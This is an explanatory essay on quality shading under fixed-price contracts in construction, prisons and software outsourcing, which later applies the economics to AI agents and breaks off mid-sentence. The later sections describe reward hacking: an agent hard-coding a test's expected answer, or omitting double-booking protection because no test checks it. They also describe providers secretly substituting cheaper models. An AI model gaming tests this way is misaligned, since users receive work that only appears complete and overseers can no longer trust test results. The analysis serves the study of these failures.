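# Quality shading under fixed-price contracts in construction and software outsourcing, and its analogues in AI agents

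## Fixed-price contracts, acceptance criteria and what they leave open

Quality shading means saving money by lowering quality that a contract does not specify or that the buyer does not check. It usually occurs under fixed-price contracts, in which the buyer pays an agreed sum for a described result, whatever the work costs the supplier. A builder who agrees to put up a storeroom for $200,000 and spends $185,000 keeps $15,000. If he saves another $1,500, he keeps that too, and the buyer still pays $200,000. Some savings come from buying well or organising the crew better and harm nobody, but others lower the quality of the building.

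Jensen and Stonecash (2004), in *The Efficiency of Public Sector Outsourcing Contracts*, reviewed the evidence on what they call the "quality-shading hypothesis", the critics' claim that governments save money by outsourcing because they get worse services. They found no consensus. Some studies reported shading, while a 1996 report by Australia's Industry Commission found that service had improved in some cases and declined in others. The Commission concluded that the declines appeared to come from poor specifications and inadequate monitoring. If that is right, quality depends largely on what the contract describes, who inspects the work, and when the buyer loses the right to complain. Two small invented jobs show how these fit together.

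### A storeroom

A shop owner wants a storeroom with painted block walls. She hires an architect to design it and later oversee the work. Private building contracts in the United States often follow a standard pattern, and *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) lists the six usual parts: bidding documents, general conditions, supplementary conditions, specifications, drawings, and reports on the physical state of the site. Contractors calculate their bids from the drawings and specifications, which contain the technical detail. Three contractors bid for the storeroom, and the owner signs a contract with the lowest bidder for $200,000.

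A week in, the crew hits softer soil than the site report described, and the architect has to redraw the foundations. No contractor will do work beyond a fixed-price contract for free, and Bajari and colleagues note that courts have recognised that changes to the plans entitle him to compensation. So the parties negotiate a change order, which is an agreed alteration to the scope, price or schedule after the contract is signed. The American Institute of Architects' standard form records the change in the work and any adjustment to the price and completion date, and the owner, contractor and architect all sign it. Here they agree on $8,000 and six more days. If they had not agreed, many contracts would have let the architect issue a "change directive", which orders the work on a proposed basis for payment while the parties continue to dispute the price.

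Meanwhile, the architect inspects the work. Inspection terms vary among private contracts, but the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US federal purchasing, has a standard clause. FAR's *Inspection of Construction* (1996) requires the contractor to run its own inspection system and keep the records, and allows the government to inspect and test the work at any place and any reasonable time before acceptance. The contractor must replace work that does not conform to the contract without charge, unless the government decides that the public interest favours keeping it at an adjusted price. The government may also open up finished work. If this reveals a material defect that is the contractor's fault, the contractor pays for the opening and the repair; if the work is sound, the government pays. Inspectors therefore have some reason not to open up a wall on a vague suspicion.

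Acceptance is the buyer's formal agreement that the work meets the contract. Under the FAR clause, it is final except for latent defects (those a reasonable inspection would have missed), fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and any warranty rights. The shop owner's contract works similarly. Her architect inspects the finished storeroom, lists a sticking door and a missing downpipe, and approves the job once the contractor has fixed both. She then pays the balance of $208,000.

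Suppose a fixed-price contract specifies "paint, white" for the outside walls but leaves open the product and the number of coats. The contractor applies a single coat of the cheapest exterior paint he can find and saves $1,500. The walls are white on the day of acceptance. Three winters later the paint peels, and the owner can't point to any term the contractor failed to meet.

### A booking system

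The software contract works in much the same way, though some of its parts have different names. A veterinary clinic agrees to pay a small software firm a fixed price of $40,000 for an online appointment booking system. Their contract contains a statement of work, which describes what the supplier must deliver, and acceptance criteria, which are the tests or conditions a deliverable must meet before the buyer has to accept and pay for it. The clinic's contract has twelve criteria, including that clients can book, move and cancel appointments, that staff can see the day's appointments, and that clients get a reminder the day before.

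All this has to exist before the programming starts. Fink and Lichtenstein (2014) observe in *Why Project Size Matters for Contract Choice in Software Development Outsourcing* that fixed-price contracts require formal planning and fairly complete requirements, whereas hourly contracts can start from loose requirements that client and supplier refine as they go. The clinic's manager has never specified software before, and halfway through the project she realises that she wants clients to pay a deposit by card. The statement of work does not mention deposits, so the firm asks for a $6,000 change order. She had also assumed that "reminder" meant a text message, but the firm has built an email reminder, and the statement of work supports either reading.

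On delivery she runs the twelve checks, all of them pass, and she pays $46,000. None of the checks tested whether two clients could book the same slot at the same moment, how fast the system would run with ten years of records, or whether another programmer could understand the code. The shop owner could look at her wall, but the clinic's manager sees only screens and would learn little from reading the code behind them. Fink and Lichtenstein cite earlier work arguing that a fixed price may lead software suppliers to save money on quality because quality is harder to measure than cost.

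### Who pays when the work costs more

Both jobs had a fixed price, called lump-sum in construction. Two other arrangements come up constantly in the research. A unit-price contract fixes a price per unit of each item and pays for the quantities actually used. A time-and-materials contract pays for hours worked and materials used at agreed rates. (Building also has the cost-plus contract, a close relative of time-and-materials, in which the buyer reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee.)

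Suppose everyone expected the crew to dig out 100 cubic metres of earth for the storeroom, at a cost to the contractor of $50 per cubic metre, but the crew has to move 150, with no change to the drawings that would justify a change order. The contractor's cost rises from $5,000 to $7,500.

| Contract | What the buyer pays for the digging | Who bears the cost of extra quantity | Who bears the cost of slow or expensive work |
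|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, with $6,000 allowed for digging | $6,000 | Contractor | Contractor |
| Unit price, at $60 per cubic metre | $9,000 | Buyer | Contractor |
| Time-and-materials | Every hour and all materials, at the agreed rates | Buyer | Buyer, up to any ceiling |

The contractor loses $1,500 on this item under the fixed price and makes $1,500 under the unit price. If each metre had cost him $70 to dig, he would have lost money under the unit price too, because that contract protects him against surprises in quantity but not against his own inefficiency.

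The federal rules describe the two ends of the range similarly. Under FAR's *Fixed-Price Contracts*, a firm fixed price puts on the contractor "maximum risk and full responsibility for all costs". FAR's *Time-and-materials contracts* (2026) states that such contracts give the contractor no positive profit incentive to control cost or use labour efficiently. Officials must therefore watch how the contractor works, and the contract must include a ceiling price that the contractor exceeds at its own risk. A painter on an hourly rate has little reason to skip the second coat, but might take longer than necessary to apply it.

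Fixed prices are common in both construction and software outsourcing. Fink and Lichtenstein tabulate earlier research on software outsourcing, and fixed price was the most common contract type in all nine entries. Its share ranged from 40% to 100%, but both extremes come from samples of fewer than twenty projects, and most of the other shares are around 60%. In US federal buying, fixed price is the default under FAR's *Types of Contracts*, and since an executive order of April 30, 2026, agency heads have had to approve a written justification for most large contracts of other types. Whether buyers should choose fixed prices depends on how fixed-price projects turn out.

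### The trouble with road contracts

Much of the best economic evidence on contractors' behaviour comes from roads and bridges, because transport departments publish the bids they receive. Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2023), in *Scaling Auctions as Insurance*, report that most US government spending on highways and bridges goes through unit-price auctions, in which firms bid a price for each item. They studied bridge maintenance in Massachusetts, which uses these auctions, and they report that the transport departments of 40 other states do too. The department's designers estimate the quantity of each item, and the firm with the lowest total at those estimates wins. The department then pays the winner its unit prices for the quantities actually used.

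Florida buys small projects under both fixed-price and unit-price contracts. Luo and Takahashi (2022), in *Bidding for Contracts under Uncertain Demand*, followed its projects through design, auction and construction. State engineers first estimate the quantity of every item. The project manager then chooses the type of contract, under a guideline that reserves fixed prices for projects with a low risk of unforeseen conditions. For a fixed-price job, each firm bids one total. For a unit-price job, it bids a price for each item, such as an electronic message sign or a day of labour. If the state later needs more signs or more days, the unit-price contractor is paid for them at its listed rates, while the fixed-price contractor gets no adjustment for changes to items already in the contract. Luo and Takahashi calculate that a different firm would have won 10.3% of the unit-price contracts if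 the state had known the final quantities and chosen by final payment, with the bids unchanged.

Pricing each item separately allows a skewed bid, which a single total price rules out. A firm that expects the engineers to have underestimated how many signs are needed can bid a high price per sign and a very low price for an item it expects to be needed less than estimated. This keeps its total bid low and its eventual payment high. Skewed bidding has no direct counterpart in the storeroom or the booking system.

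A contractor paid per tonne of asphalt, unlike one paid a fixed total, has no reason to lay fewer tonnes, as long as the price covers its cost and someone weighs the trucks. It still gains from using a cheaper mix if the specification allows one or nobody tests it. Findings from unit-price roads are therefore some evidence about cheap materials under a fixed price, but weaker evidence about skimping on amounts or how contractors recover a low bid.

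"Fixed-price" also has two meanings. Under FAR's *Pricing fixed-price construction contracts* (2026), officials may price a fixed-price contract as a lump sum, by the unit, or as a mixture, so a federal contracting officer would call the unit-price road contract fixed-price. Luo and Takahashi, however, treat fixed-price and unit-price contracts as opposites. From here on, "fixed-price" has the economists' narrower meaning of an agreed sum for the whole result.

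### What shading is not

In the paint example, the specification required only white paint, so the contractor who put on one cheap coat shaded quality. If the specification had called for two coats, applying one would have been a breach of contract, and the owner could have demanded the other. If he had also signed a record stating that his crew had applied two, he would have committed fraud. The difference matters because, under the FAR clause, the buyer can still make a claim for fraud or latent defects after acceptance, but has no claim over a thin coat that satisfies the words of the contract unless a warranty covers it.

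A contractor who knowingly leaves out a specified coat has broken the contract even if nobody finds out, although he has the same motive and opportunity as one who shades quality without breaking the terms. Often, though, the contract's wording is loose ("a workmanlike finish") and the buyer never looks closely enough to tell whether the work meets it. Most pure shading affects quality of this sort, which economists call non-contractible because it matters to the buyer but nobody can describe or verify it well enough to enforce it.

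A contractor who honestly underestimates a job sets the price too low. If he allows three days for walls that take six, he loses money, but the walls may be excellent. Competitive bidding tends to select contractors who make this mistake, since the lowest bidder is often the one who most underestimated the cost (the winner's curse). Lack of skill can produce bad work without any intent to save money or effort. A painter who does not know that damp block needs a primer will do his best and still produce a peeling wall.

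Real cases mix these. A contractor who underbid in good faith may find in the third month that he is losing money, and only then look for coats to skip. A firm that hires untrained painters because they are cheap is shading, even though the painters themselves lack skill. The parties' own accounts of the cause are also unreliable. Bajari and colleagues describe how, when a job needs changes, the buyer may suspect inadequate workmanship while the contractor blames poor planning and incomplete specifications, and either may be right.

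The pattern of faults helps somewhat to distinguish shading from poor skill, since poor skill should show everywhere while shading should be concentrated where nobody looks. This guide is imperfect because inspectors catch the unskilled work they can see and have it redone, so the remaining faults are hidden in both cases. Some kinds of quality cannot be measured reliably at all. Jensen and Stonecash give the example of cleaning, which can only be judged on the spot, by observers who differ on what counts as clean. They also cite critics who suspected that contractors' efforts to mislead inspectors had biased the ratings in one well-known study.

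### AI agents and their acceptance tests

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a browser. An agent given the clinic's booking system would read the existing files, write code, run it and revise it in response to error messages, possibly for hours, with nobody watching the individual steps.

The person who set the task still needs a way to decide whether the work is done. For code, this is usually a set of automated tests, short programs that run the new software and compare its output with the right answer. They serve the same purpose as the clinic's twelve checks, but are faster and more literal. Sometimes the agent can read the tests and run them any number of times while it works. A held-out test is one the agent could not see while working, like an inspection the contractor did not know about.

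Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used to judge a task without doing what it was meant to measure. The name comes from training, where such a score often serves as the model's reward. Suppose one of the tests books an appointment for a dog called Rex on May 3 and expects the answer "confirmed". An agent could pass by writing code that returns "confirmed" for Rex on May 3 and stores nothing. That would breach the statement of work on any reading. An agent that builds a working calendar but leaves out protection against double booking, because no test covers it, commits a milder fault, much closer to the single coat of paint.

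## Why a fixed price rewards cutting quality that nobody measures

The contractor who gave the storeroom one coat of cheap paint kept the $1,500 he saved and left the owner with a peeling wall. A little algebra shows why he did it, roughly how far he would go, and what would stop him. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) set out the standard version in *The Proper Scope of Government*, to work out when a government should pay a private firm to run a service such as a prison and when it should employ its own staff.

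### The supplier's choice

In their model, a buyer and a supplier agree on a price for a basic service. Nobody can foresee everything that might come up, so the contract leaves the supplier some freedom in how he does the work. He can spend effort looking for cheaper ways to do it, such as hiring less experienced guards or using thinner paint. This effort, e, measured in dollars, saves him c(e) and lowers quality by an amount worth b(e) to the buyer. Hart and colleagues assume that the contract is vague enough that these savings don't breach it, and that both sides can see the lost quality but neither could prove it to a court, which makes it non-contractible.

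The supplier receives the agreed price whatever he does, so his gain from cutting costs is c(e) − e. He continues as long as another dollar of effort saves him more than a dollar, and stops where

c′(e) = 1.

Here c′(e) is the extra saving from one more dollar of effort. The buyer's loss appears nowhere in this calculation. If buyer and supplier could choose the effort that made them best off together, they would subtract that loss and stop where

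c′(e) − b′(e) = 1.

Each dollar of effort does some harm, so the joint optimum lies at a lower level of effort than the supplier chooses.

In an invented example, the supplier saves c(e) = 20√e dollars and the buyer loses b(e) = 12√e dollars in quality, so each dollar saved costs the buyer 60 cents.

| Effort | Supplier's saving | Buyer's loss | Supplier's gain (saving − effort) | Joint surplus (saving − loss − effort) |
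|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 80 | 48 | 64 | +16 |
| 64 | 160 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| 100 | 200 | 120 | 100 | −20 |
| 144 | 240 | 144 | 96 | −48 |

The buyer and supplier together do best when the supplier puts an effort of 16 into finding savings, which gives them a combined surplus of 16. The supplier instead chooses an effort of 100, which maximizes his own gain but leaves the two of them 20 worse off in total than if he had never looked for savings.

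Each cut in this example saves more than it destroys, so the waste comes from the supplier's effort to find ever smaller savings. Those savings would not be worth finding if he had to count the 60 cents of quality the buyer loses on each dollar saved. If each dollar saved destroyed $1.20 of quality, the best level of effort for the two together would be zero. The supplier would still choose 100, and the joint loss would be 140. Hart and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, although they remark that failing to train prison guards could be one.

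(They also assume that harm grows at least in proportion to effort, which a square root does not do. Replacing 12√e with 1.5e satisfies that condition and gives the same two effort levels, 16 and 100, with surpluses of +40 and −50. The straight line breaks another of their assumptions at high effort, because the last cuts then destroy more than they save. The result that the supplier overdoes it survives either way.)

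Paying a higher fixed price does not help, because the supplier receives the same amount whether or not he cuts quality. A shop owner who pays $220,000 rather than $200,000 for the same loosely described storeroom gives her contractor the same reason to skip a coat. The problem arises in the model even though both parties foresee the cuts. A buyer who expects to lose 120 in quality offers 120 less, so the supplier, who gains only 100 from his cuts, bears the whole loss of 20. He would be better off if he could credibly promise to stop at 16.

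### Employees, contractors and cost-plus

The model also covers improvements in quality, which critics of outsourcing tend to leave out. The contractor can spend effort, i, on improving the service, which adds β(i) to its value, net of the improvement's cost. He can cut costs without permission, but he has to negotiate with the buyer to get paid for an improvement. Hart and colleagues assume that the two split the gain equally, so the contractor invests too little in improvements.

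An employee needs permission both to cut costs and to improve quality. She shares the net benefit of a cost cut with her employer, so she takes the harm to quality into account. But she gets at most half the benefit of any idea she has, and less if the employer could carry it out without her. Hart and colleagues use λ for the fraction of the benefit that depends on her staying, so her share is λ/2.

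Suppose, to extend the invented example, that β(i) = 20√i.

| Who runs the service | Effort on cost cuts | Effort on improvements | Net change in quality | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 16 | 100 | +152 | 116 |
| Contractor | 100 | 25 | −20 | 55 |
| Employee the buyer cannot replace (λ = 1) | 4 | 25 | +76 | 87 |
| Employee the buyer can partly replace (λ = ½) | 1 | 6.25 | +38 | 50.75 |

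The contractor delivers the worst quality here but still produces more total surplus than the replaceable employee, because the employee changes almost nothing. If the contractor's cost cuts did less harm, his quality would be better than the employee's too. Hart and colleagues prove that costs are always lower with the contractor but that quality can be higher or lower, and they think private provision improves both cost and quality in arguably most cases. The model therefore gives a reason to expect shading on the parts of a job where cost cuts do a lot of harm and improvements matter little, but not to expect bad work from contractors in general.

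Hart and colleagues also don't compare a fixed price with cost-plus, because they assume that nobody can verify the supplier's costs, which rules out reimbursing them. But the comparison is easy to add to the first example. A supplier whose buyer reimburses every dollar keeps none of the savings, so he makes no effort to find any, and the surplus is 0. That is better than the −20 under a fixed price and worse than the +16 at the joint optimum. If he kept 40 cents of each dollar saved, he would maximise 8√e − e and choose the jointly optimal effort, e = 16. The fixed price leads to too much cost-cutting in this example because he keeps all of the saving, while society gains only 40% of it.

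Hart and colleagues mention a real shift to fixed prices. American private hospitals used to receive their costs plus a margin, which proved extremely expensive. Fixed fees for each service later replaced that arrangement, and Hart and colleagues consider such fees very similar to the contract in their model. Worries about falling quality grew after the change.

### What a detailed prison contract left out

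A careful buyer cannot always write down everything that matters, even for prisons, where contracts can be very detailed. When Hart and colleagues wrote, the American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, had 463 standards for adult institutions, 38 of them mandatory. The food standards covered the number of meals, the calories and the time between meals, and a contractor would have found these hard to get around. Many other standards only required the prison to have a written policy on a subject, without specifying its contents.

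The staffing rules left the most room to cut quality. New officers needed 120 hours of training in their first year, but the standards set few requirements for its quality. One Tennessee contract also required that, during the first year, a quarter of the security staff have at least a year's experience. A contractor could hire cheaper guards without breaking either rule.

There is little evidence of what contractors did with this freedom. Tennessee compared one privately run prison with two state-run prisons over fifteen months and rated all three very highly. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 in the state prisons. It also reported 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6. The state's evaluators played down these figures because the prisons may have recorded incidents differently, and with only three prisons it is hard to say they were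 wrong.

A detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, went much worse. A company called ESMOR won the contract to run it by heavily underbidding a competitor, partly by assuming lower wages. The contract specified what types of workers to hire, but ESMOR could still shade quality by hiring people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. It also clearly breached the contract by failing to give guards the required training, and the immigration service did little to enforce the terms. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

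### Paying for one task and getting less of another

Cost cutting and quality improvement often compete for the supplier's time, though Hart and colleagues treat them as separate efforts that do not. A programmer with a week left may not have time both to make the twelfth acceptance test pass and to tidy the code that the clinic's next programmer will have to read. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how paying for a measured task affects an unmeasured one.

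Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a home renovation. Timely completion is easy to measure, and commercial building contracts often reward it, but home renovation contracts rarely do, even though delays can make a household miserable. Their explanation is that a homeowner also cares about things she cannot measure, such as courtesy and attention to detail. They assume that the contractor will work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus and does not mind how he divides them, so he divides them as the owner asks. If she offers any bonus for speed, he spends no time on care, because that time would earn him nothing extra.

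Suppose a contractor willingly works 40 hours, and the job is worth $100 × √(hours on care × hours on speed) to the owner. If he spends 20 hours on each, the job is worth $2,000. If the owner pays him a bonus of a dollar for each hour's worth of speed, he puts at least 40 hours into speed and none into care, which makes the job worth nothing. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the contractor does not mind risk and the owner can measure speed perfectly.

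Real contractors do not abandon all care for a dollar an hour. The result is this stark because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an hour on one task tires the contractor exactly as much as an hour on the other, and that a job done without care is worthless. In their more general version, the size of the best bonus for the measured task depends on

B_m − B_u × (C_mu / C_uu).

B_m and B_u are the value to the buyer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C_mu is how much effort on one task raises the cost of more effort on the other, and C_uu is how much effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of more effort on that same task. When the tasks compete, C_mu is positive, and the best bonus shrinks and can even become a penalty. The best bonus grows when one task makes the other easier, because C_mu is then negative. If writing clean code also helps a programmer finish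 sooner, paying for speed would not hurt the code much and might improve it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that the bonus may instead be missing because homeowners change their minds so often that a completion date would soon lose its force. Their model does not show which explanation is right.

This theory recommends fixed wages, but it does not support fixed prices, which give the opposite incentive. A painter on a fixed wage earns the same whether he uses one tin of paint or two, because his employer pays for the paint, while a painter on a fixed price pays for the second tin himself. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, a fixed price is a very strong bonus for one measured thing, low cost, so it draws effort away from everything the buyer does not measure. They cite work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole as showing that concern for quality helps to explain why buyers use cost-plus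 contracts. The argument does not require the reward to be money, so it could also apply to an AI agent whose developer rewards it with a score.

People with strong incentives have less reason to cut quality when they own the asset they work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of fast-food chains, which ran about 30% of their restaurants themselves and franchised the rest. Franchisees had a very strong incentive because they paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. The chains could give franchisees strong incentives because the franchisees owned the restaurant's future value and would lose by running it down. The storeroom contractor has a similarly strong incentive but doesn't own the storeroom, and he would probably buy the second tin if he were building it for himself.

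A buyer can also split the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find it best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the hard-to-measure tasks to another with weak incentives. For the clinic, this might mean paying the software firm a fixed price to build the booking system and paying someone else by the hour to look for faults in it.

### When the job is likely to change

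*Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) uses construction to explain why so many buyers choose fixed prices even though they encourage shading. A fixed price keeps costs down but makes changes expensive to negotiate, so it suits simple projects, while cost-plus suits complex ones.

Bajari and colleagues restate the model in a form that fits on a page. The buyer decides how thoroughly to design the project before work starts. Let τ be the probability that the plans cover whatever happens. Better plans cost more to draw up, and more still when the project is complex. If the plans do cover what happens, the buyer gets the full value of the project under either contract. If they don't, she loses some of it, and she loses more under a fixed price because she has to haggle over the change order. On the other side, the work itself costs less under a fixed price because the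 contractor has a reason to economise. For a given design, the fixed price is the better choice when

extra cost of the work under cost-plus > (1 − τ) × extra loss from haggling under a fixed price.

Suppose the storeroom would cost $12,000 more under cost-plus, and a gap in the plans would cost the owner $40,000 more under a fixed price. The two contracts have the same expected cost when the chance of a gap is 30%. A plain block storeroom on surveyed ground might have a 10% chance, which makes the expected haggling cost $4,000, so she should choose the fixed price. For a laboratory with a 50% chance, the expected cost is $20,000, so she should choose cost-plus. She could instead pay her architect to draw better plans for the laboratory, but its complexity makes gaps both likely and expensive to close.

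The model implies that fixed prices and thorough plans belong together, because each gap in the plan costs more under a fixed price. A buyer who signs a fixed-price contract on an incomplete design, roughly as the clinic's manager did, gets the disadvantages of both.

In this model, the loss comes from haggling over changes, and the contractor does not shade quality. Haggling and quality shading tend to occur on the same projects, because a design with many gaps gives the contractor more to renegotiate and more to skimp on. But even when the drawings for a concrete floor cover every contingency, the owner may have no way of telling whether the crew compacted the gravel underneath. Bajari and Tadelis's advice to use a fixed price for simple work is therefore safest where the work is easy to inspect as well as easy to describe.

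Bajari and colleagues looked for signs of this trade-off in Northern California. They argue that buyers usually award fixed-price contracts by competitive bidding and negotiate cost-plus ones, so complex projects should be negotiated more often. Between 1995 and 2000, private owners negotiated 44% of their non-residential building projects and put only 18% out to open competitive bidding, and they were more likely to negotiate the more complicated projects. Public owners in the same region used competitive bidding for 97% of theirs. The private owners' choices fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation that Bajari and colleagues mention. Buyers learn little from a sealed bid except a price, and on a complex project they may want the contractor's advice before committing to a design.

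Dey, Fan and Zhang (2010) reach a similar division for software in *Design and Analysis of Contracts for Software Outsourcing*. Their model includes system quality, delivery date and support after delivery, and accounts for the client knowing less than the developer and wanting different things. They find that fixed-price contracts are relatively inefficient but often appropriate for simple projects with a short development time. Time-and-materials contracts work well for more complex projects, provided that the client can audit the developer efficiently and effectively. A client like the veterinary clinic would have trouble meeting that condition. Its manager could not tell whether forty hours on a timesheet were forty hours of useful work, so moving from a fixed price to an hourly rate would change what she needs to check but might not make checking any easier.

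Dey and colleagues also find that a contract they call a quality-level agreement, which ties pay to performance, can reach the best joint outcome. The model of Hart and colleagues suggests why. If the payment falls by b(e) whenever quality falls by b(e), the supplier subtracts the buyer's loss from his own gain and chooses an effort of 16. But such an agreement can cover only quality that the parties can measure, and the clinic's contract would still have no term for whether another programmer can understand the code.

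The client can shirk too. *Optimal Design and Selection of Software Outsourcing Contracts* (Tang and Liu, 2025) analyses projects where quality depends on work by both sides and neither can fully observe the other's effort. If the clinic's manager takes two weeks to answer each question about how appointments work, the firm will have to guess, and the resulting faults will look much like those caused by the firm's own shading.

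### Shading out of resentment

Economists also use "shading" in another sense. In a 2008 paper, Oliver Hart and John Moore use it to mean withholding cooperation because a party feels short-changed. A contractor who thinks the owner cheated him over the foundations might notice a mistake in the roof drawings and keep quiet about it, even though he saves nothing by this and may lose a little.

The contractor who skips a coat of paint does it to save $1,500, and he may be on excellent terms with the owner. Whether a supplier cuts quality to save money or out of resentment matters for choosing a contract, because a fixed price rewards skipping the coat but might reduce resentment by leaving the parties less to argue about after signing. It also matters for interpreting evidence. Faults that appear only after a dispute suggest resentment, while faults that also appear on friendly jobs, in places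 nobody inspects, suggest that the supplier wanted to save money. From here on, "shading" means cutting quality to save money.

### What would stop a supplier from shading

The supplier in the first example chose an effort of 100 because he bore none of the buyer's loss. Suppose he expects, for any reason, to bear a share s of it. He then maximises 20√e − s × 12√e − e, which gives √e = 10 − 6s. At a share of one third he chooses 64, and the joint loss disappears. At one half he chooses 49, and the joint surplus is +7, compared with a maximum of 16. Even a weak deterrent can prevent a large loss, because the most damaging cuts earn the supplier so little. Going from 64 to 100 earns him only 4 and costs the buyer 24.

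Liability is the most direct way to make the contractor bear a share of the cost of defects. A three-year warranty on the storeroom's paintwork, for example, would have changed his calculation. His incentive depends on how much he expects to pay, which is less if the defect might never surface, the owner might be unable to trace it to him, or his firm might have closed by then.

The supplier weighs repeat business in the same calculation. If he stops at 16, he gives up 36 on that job, so he needs to expect future work worth more than 36. If the buyer has an even chance of discovering the cuts before she awards the next contract, he needs to expect more than 72. The paint takes three winters to peel, and by then she may have hired him twice more. Buyers seem to rely on reputation where they can. Bajari and colleagues found that negotiated projects in Northern California tended to go to larger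 and more experienced contractors. A buyer who has to accept the lowest sealed bid is less able to reward good work.

Shading also becomes unprofitable when users can judge quality and switch suppliers. Hart and colleagues show that, with enough competition, such a supplier chooses the joint optimum, because every cut in quality lowers the price it can charge. They think this plausibly describes schools but not hospitals, because patients often cannot tell whether a hospital has left out care to save money. The users must also want what the buyer wants. Hart and colleagues reject letting convicts choose their own prison because prisons would compete by allowing drugs, gangs and perhaps easy escapes. For weapons, they instead suggest writing precise performance requirements, so that most of the quality becomes contractible.

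Some suppliers dislike doing bad work. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this by assuming that people will work up to a point without incentive pay. A painter who minds leaving a wall that will peel acts as though he bore part of the loss himself. But competitive bidding puts him at a disadvantage. Because he plans to apply a second coat, he has to bid higher than a rival who plans to skip it, and a buyer who compares only prices will pick the rival.

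Finally, the saving may do no harm. If b(e) is zero, an effort of 100 is the joint optimum, and the surplus is +100 instead of −20. Hart and colleagues put rubbish collection close to this case, since cheaper staff or worse truck maintenance probably does little damage to the service. Often a single saving is partly harmful and partly harmless. Private prisons in the United States cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner than public ones, and lower pay for guards roughly accounts for the difference. The guards were paid less partly because there was no union premium, which need not make a prison any worse, and partly because they were less capable. Cost figures alone cannot separate the two. In the invented example, the supplier's accounts show 100 spent on finding savings and 200 saved, whether the buyer lost 120 or nothing.

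## What takes the place of price and cost for an AI agent

The contractor who skipped the second coat of paint kept $1,500, but an AI agent that leaves out the protection against double booking gains no money, because nobody pays it. If agents still shade quality, something other than profit must reward them for passing the buyer's checks, and something must discourage extra work. Both depend on who counts as the supplier.

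### Three possible suppliers

The score a model receives in training may take the place of price. Developers typically set the model many tasks, score its attempts, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the score depends only on automated tests, it works much like a fixed price, since code that passes earns full marks whether or not another programmer could read it. The scoring stops before the model is used for the clinic's work, but the habits remain. Limits on time or on tokens, the fragments of words in which language models read and write, take the place of cost. An agent that uses half its tokens on double booking has only the other half for the twelve acceptance checks, just as a contractor who has a crew for one week has less time for other work after each task.

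The company that runs the model does have money at stake, because it pays for the computing. If it charges a flat fee, it keeps whatever it does not spend, so it can save by cutting the model's reasoning short or passing the request to a smaller model. Sreenivas and Larson (2026) point out in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* that a supplier paid by the token instead gains from long-winded answers and needless reasoning, and can still profit by secretly using a cheaper model.

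The third possibility is a firm that resells an agent's work. The software firm that took the clinic's job for $40,000 could have an agent write the code. The firm would decide which model to use, how many attempts to pay for, and whether anyone reads the result, and it would keep whatever it didn't spend. This firm is an ordinary fixed-price contractor with unusual costs, and the theory of human suppliers applies to it unchanged.

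If the clinic's system lets two clients book the same slot, the cause may be that the model tends to stop once the visible tests pass, that the company capped the model's reasoning, or that the reseller picked the cheapest model available. Researchers who test a model by giving it a task and reading its code learn about the model, but very little about how companies behave when computing costs reduce their profit on a flat fee.

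### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) likens the objectives that developers give AI systems to incomplete contracts. Contracts have gaps because people make mistakes, cannot enforce some terms, and find drafting expensive. Objectives are incomplete for similar reasons, since designers make mistakes, some things of value are hard to measure, and engineering costs money.

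Law and custom add unwritten terms to human contracts, so a storeroom roof has to keep out the rain even if the contract never mentions rain. A score has no such unwritten terms. A language model's training text includes plenty about what roofs are for, but a score that doesn't count leaks gives the model no reward for using that information.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a user cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. She gives a robot an objective that covers only J of them, and the robot keeps changing the world to maximize that objective. Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and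 score higher.

That need not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states of the world worth at least u to the user is closed and bounded. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, pursuing any incomplete objective eventually lowers the user's utility below any given level. Roughly, the first condition means that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the user.

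Their worked example is a content recommendation system. The user values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The objective covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total utility of 16, and that no attribute can fall below zero. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement raises utility at first, to 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the objective is still rising, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero, which leaves utility at 14.1, less than at the start.

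The supplier in the model of Hart and colleagues stops cutting when another dollar of effort saves only a dollar. In both theorems, the robot's effort costs nothing, so the robot stops only when it has nothing left to cut. An agent on a single job may stop once the tests pass, so the theorems fit long training against one fixed score better than they fit a week's work on a booking system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell did not test a trained system.

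They also prove that the user can improve her position by regularly giving the robot a new objective, made up of the attributes that currently matter most to her relative to the resources they use. This works as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often she steps in. If it might waste resources, she can guarantee avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately.

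### Dividing a limited budget of effort

Models do not seem to care about their score and nothing else, and Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this. They assume that a piece of work has N qualities, that the evaluation covers only K of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that it has a limited amount of effort to divide. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation drives its behaviour. The agent acts as if it gave each quality the following weight:

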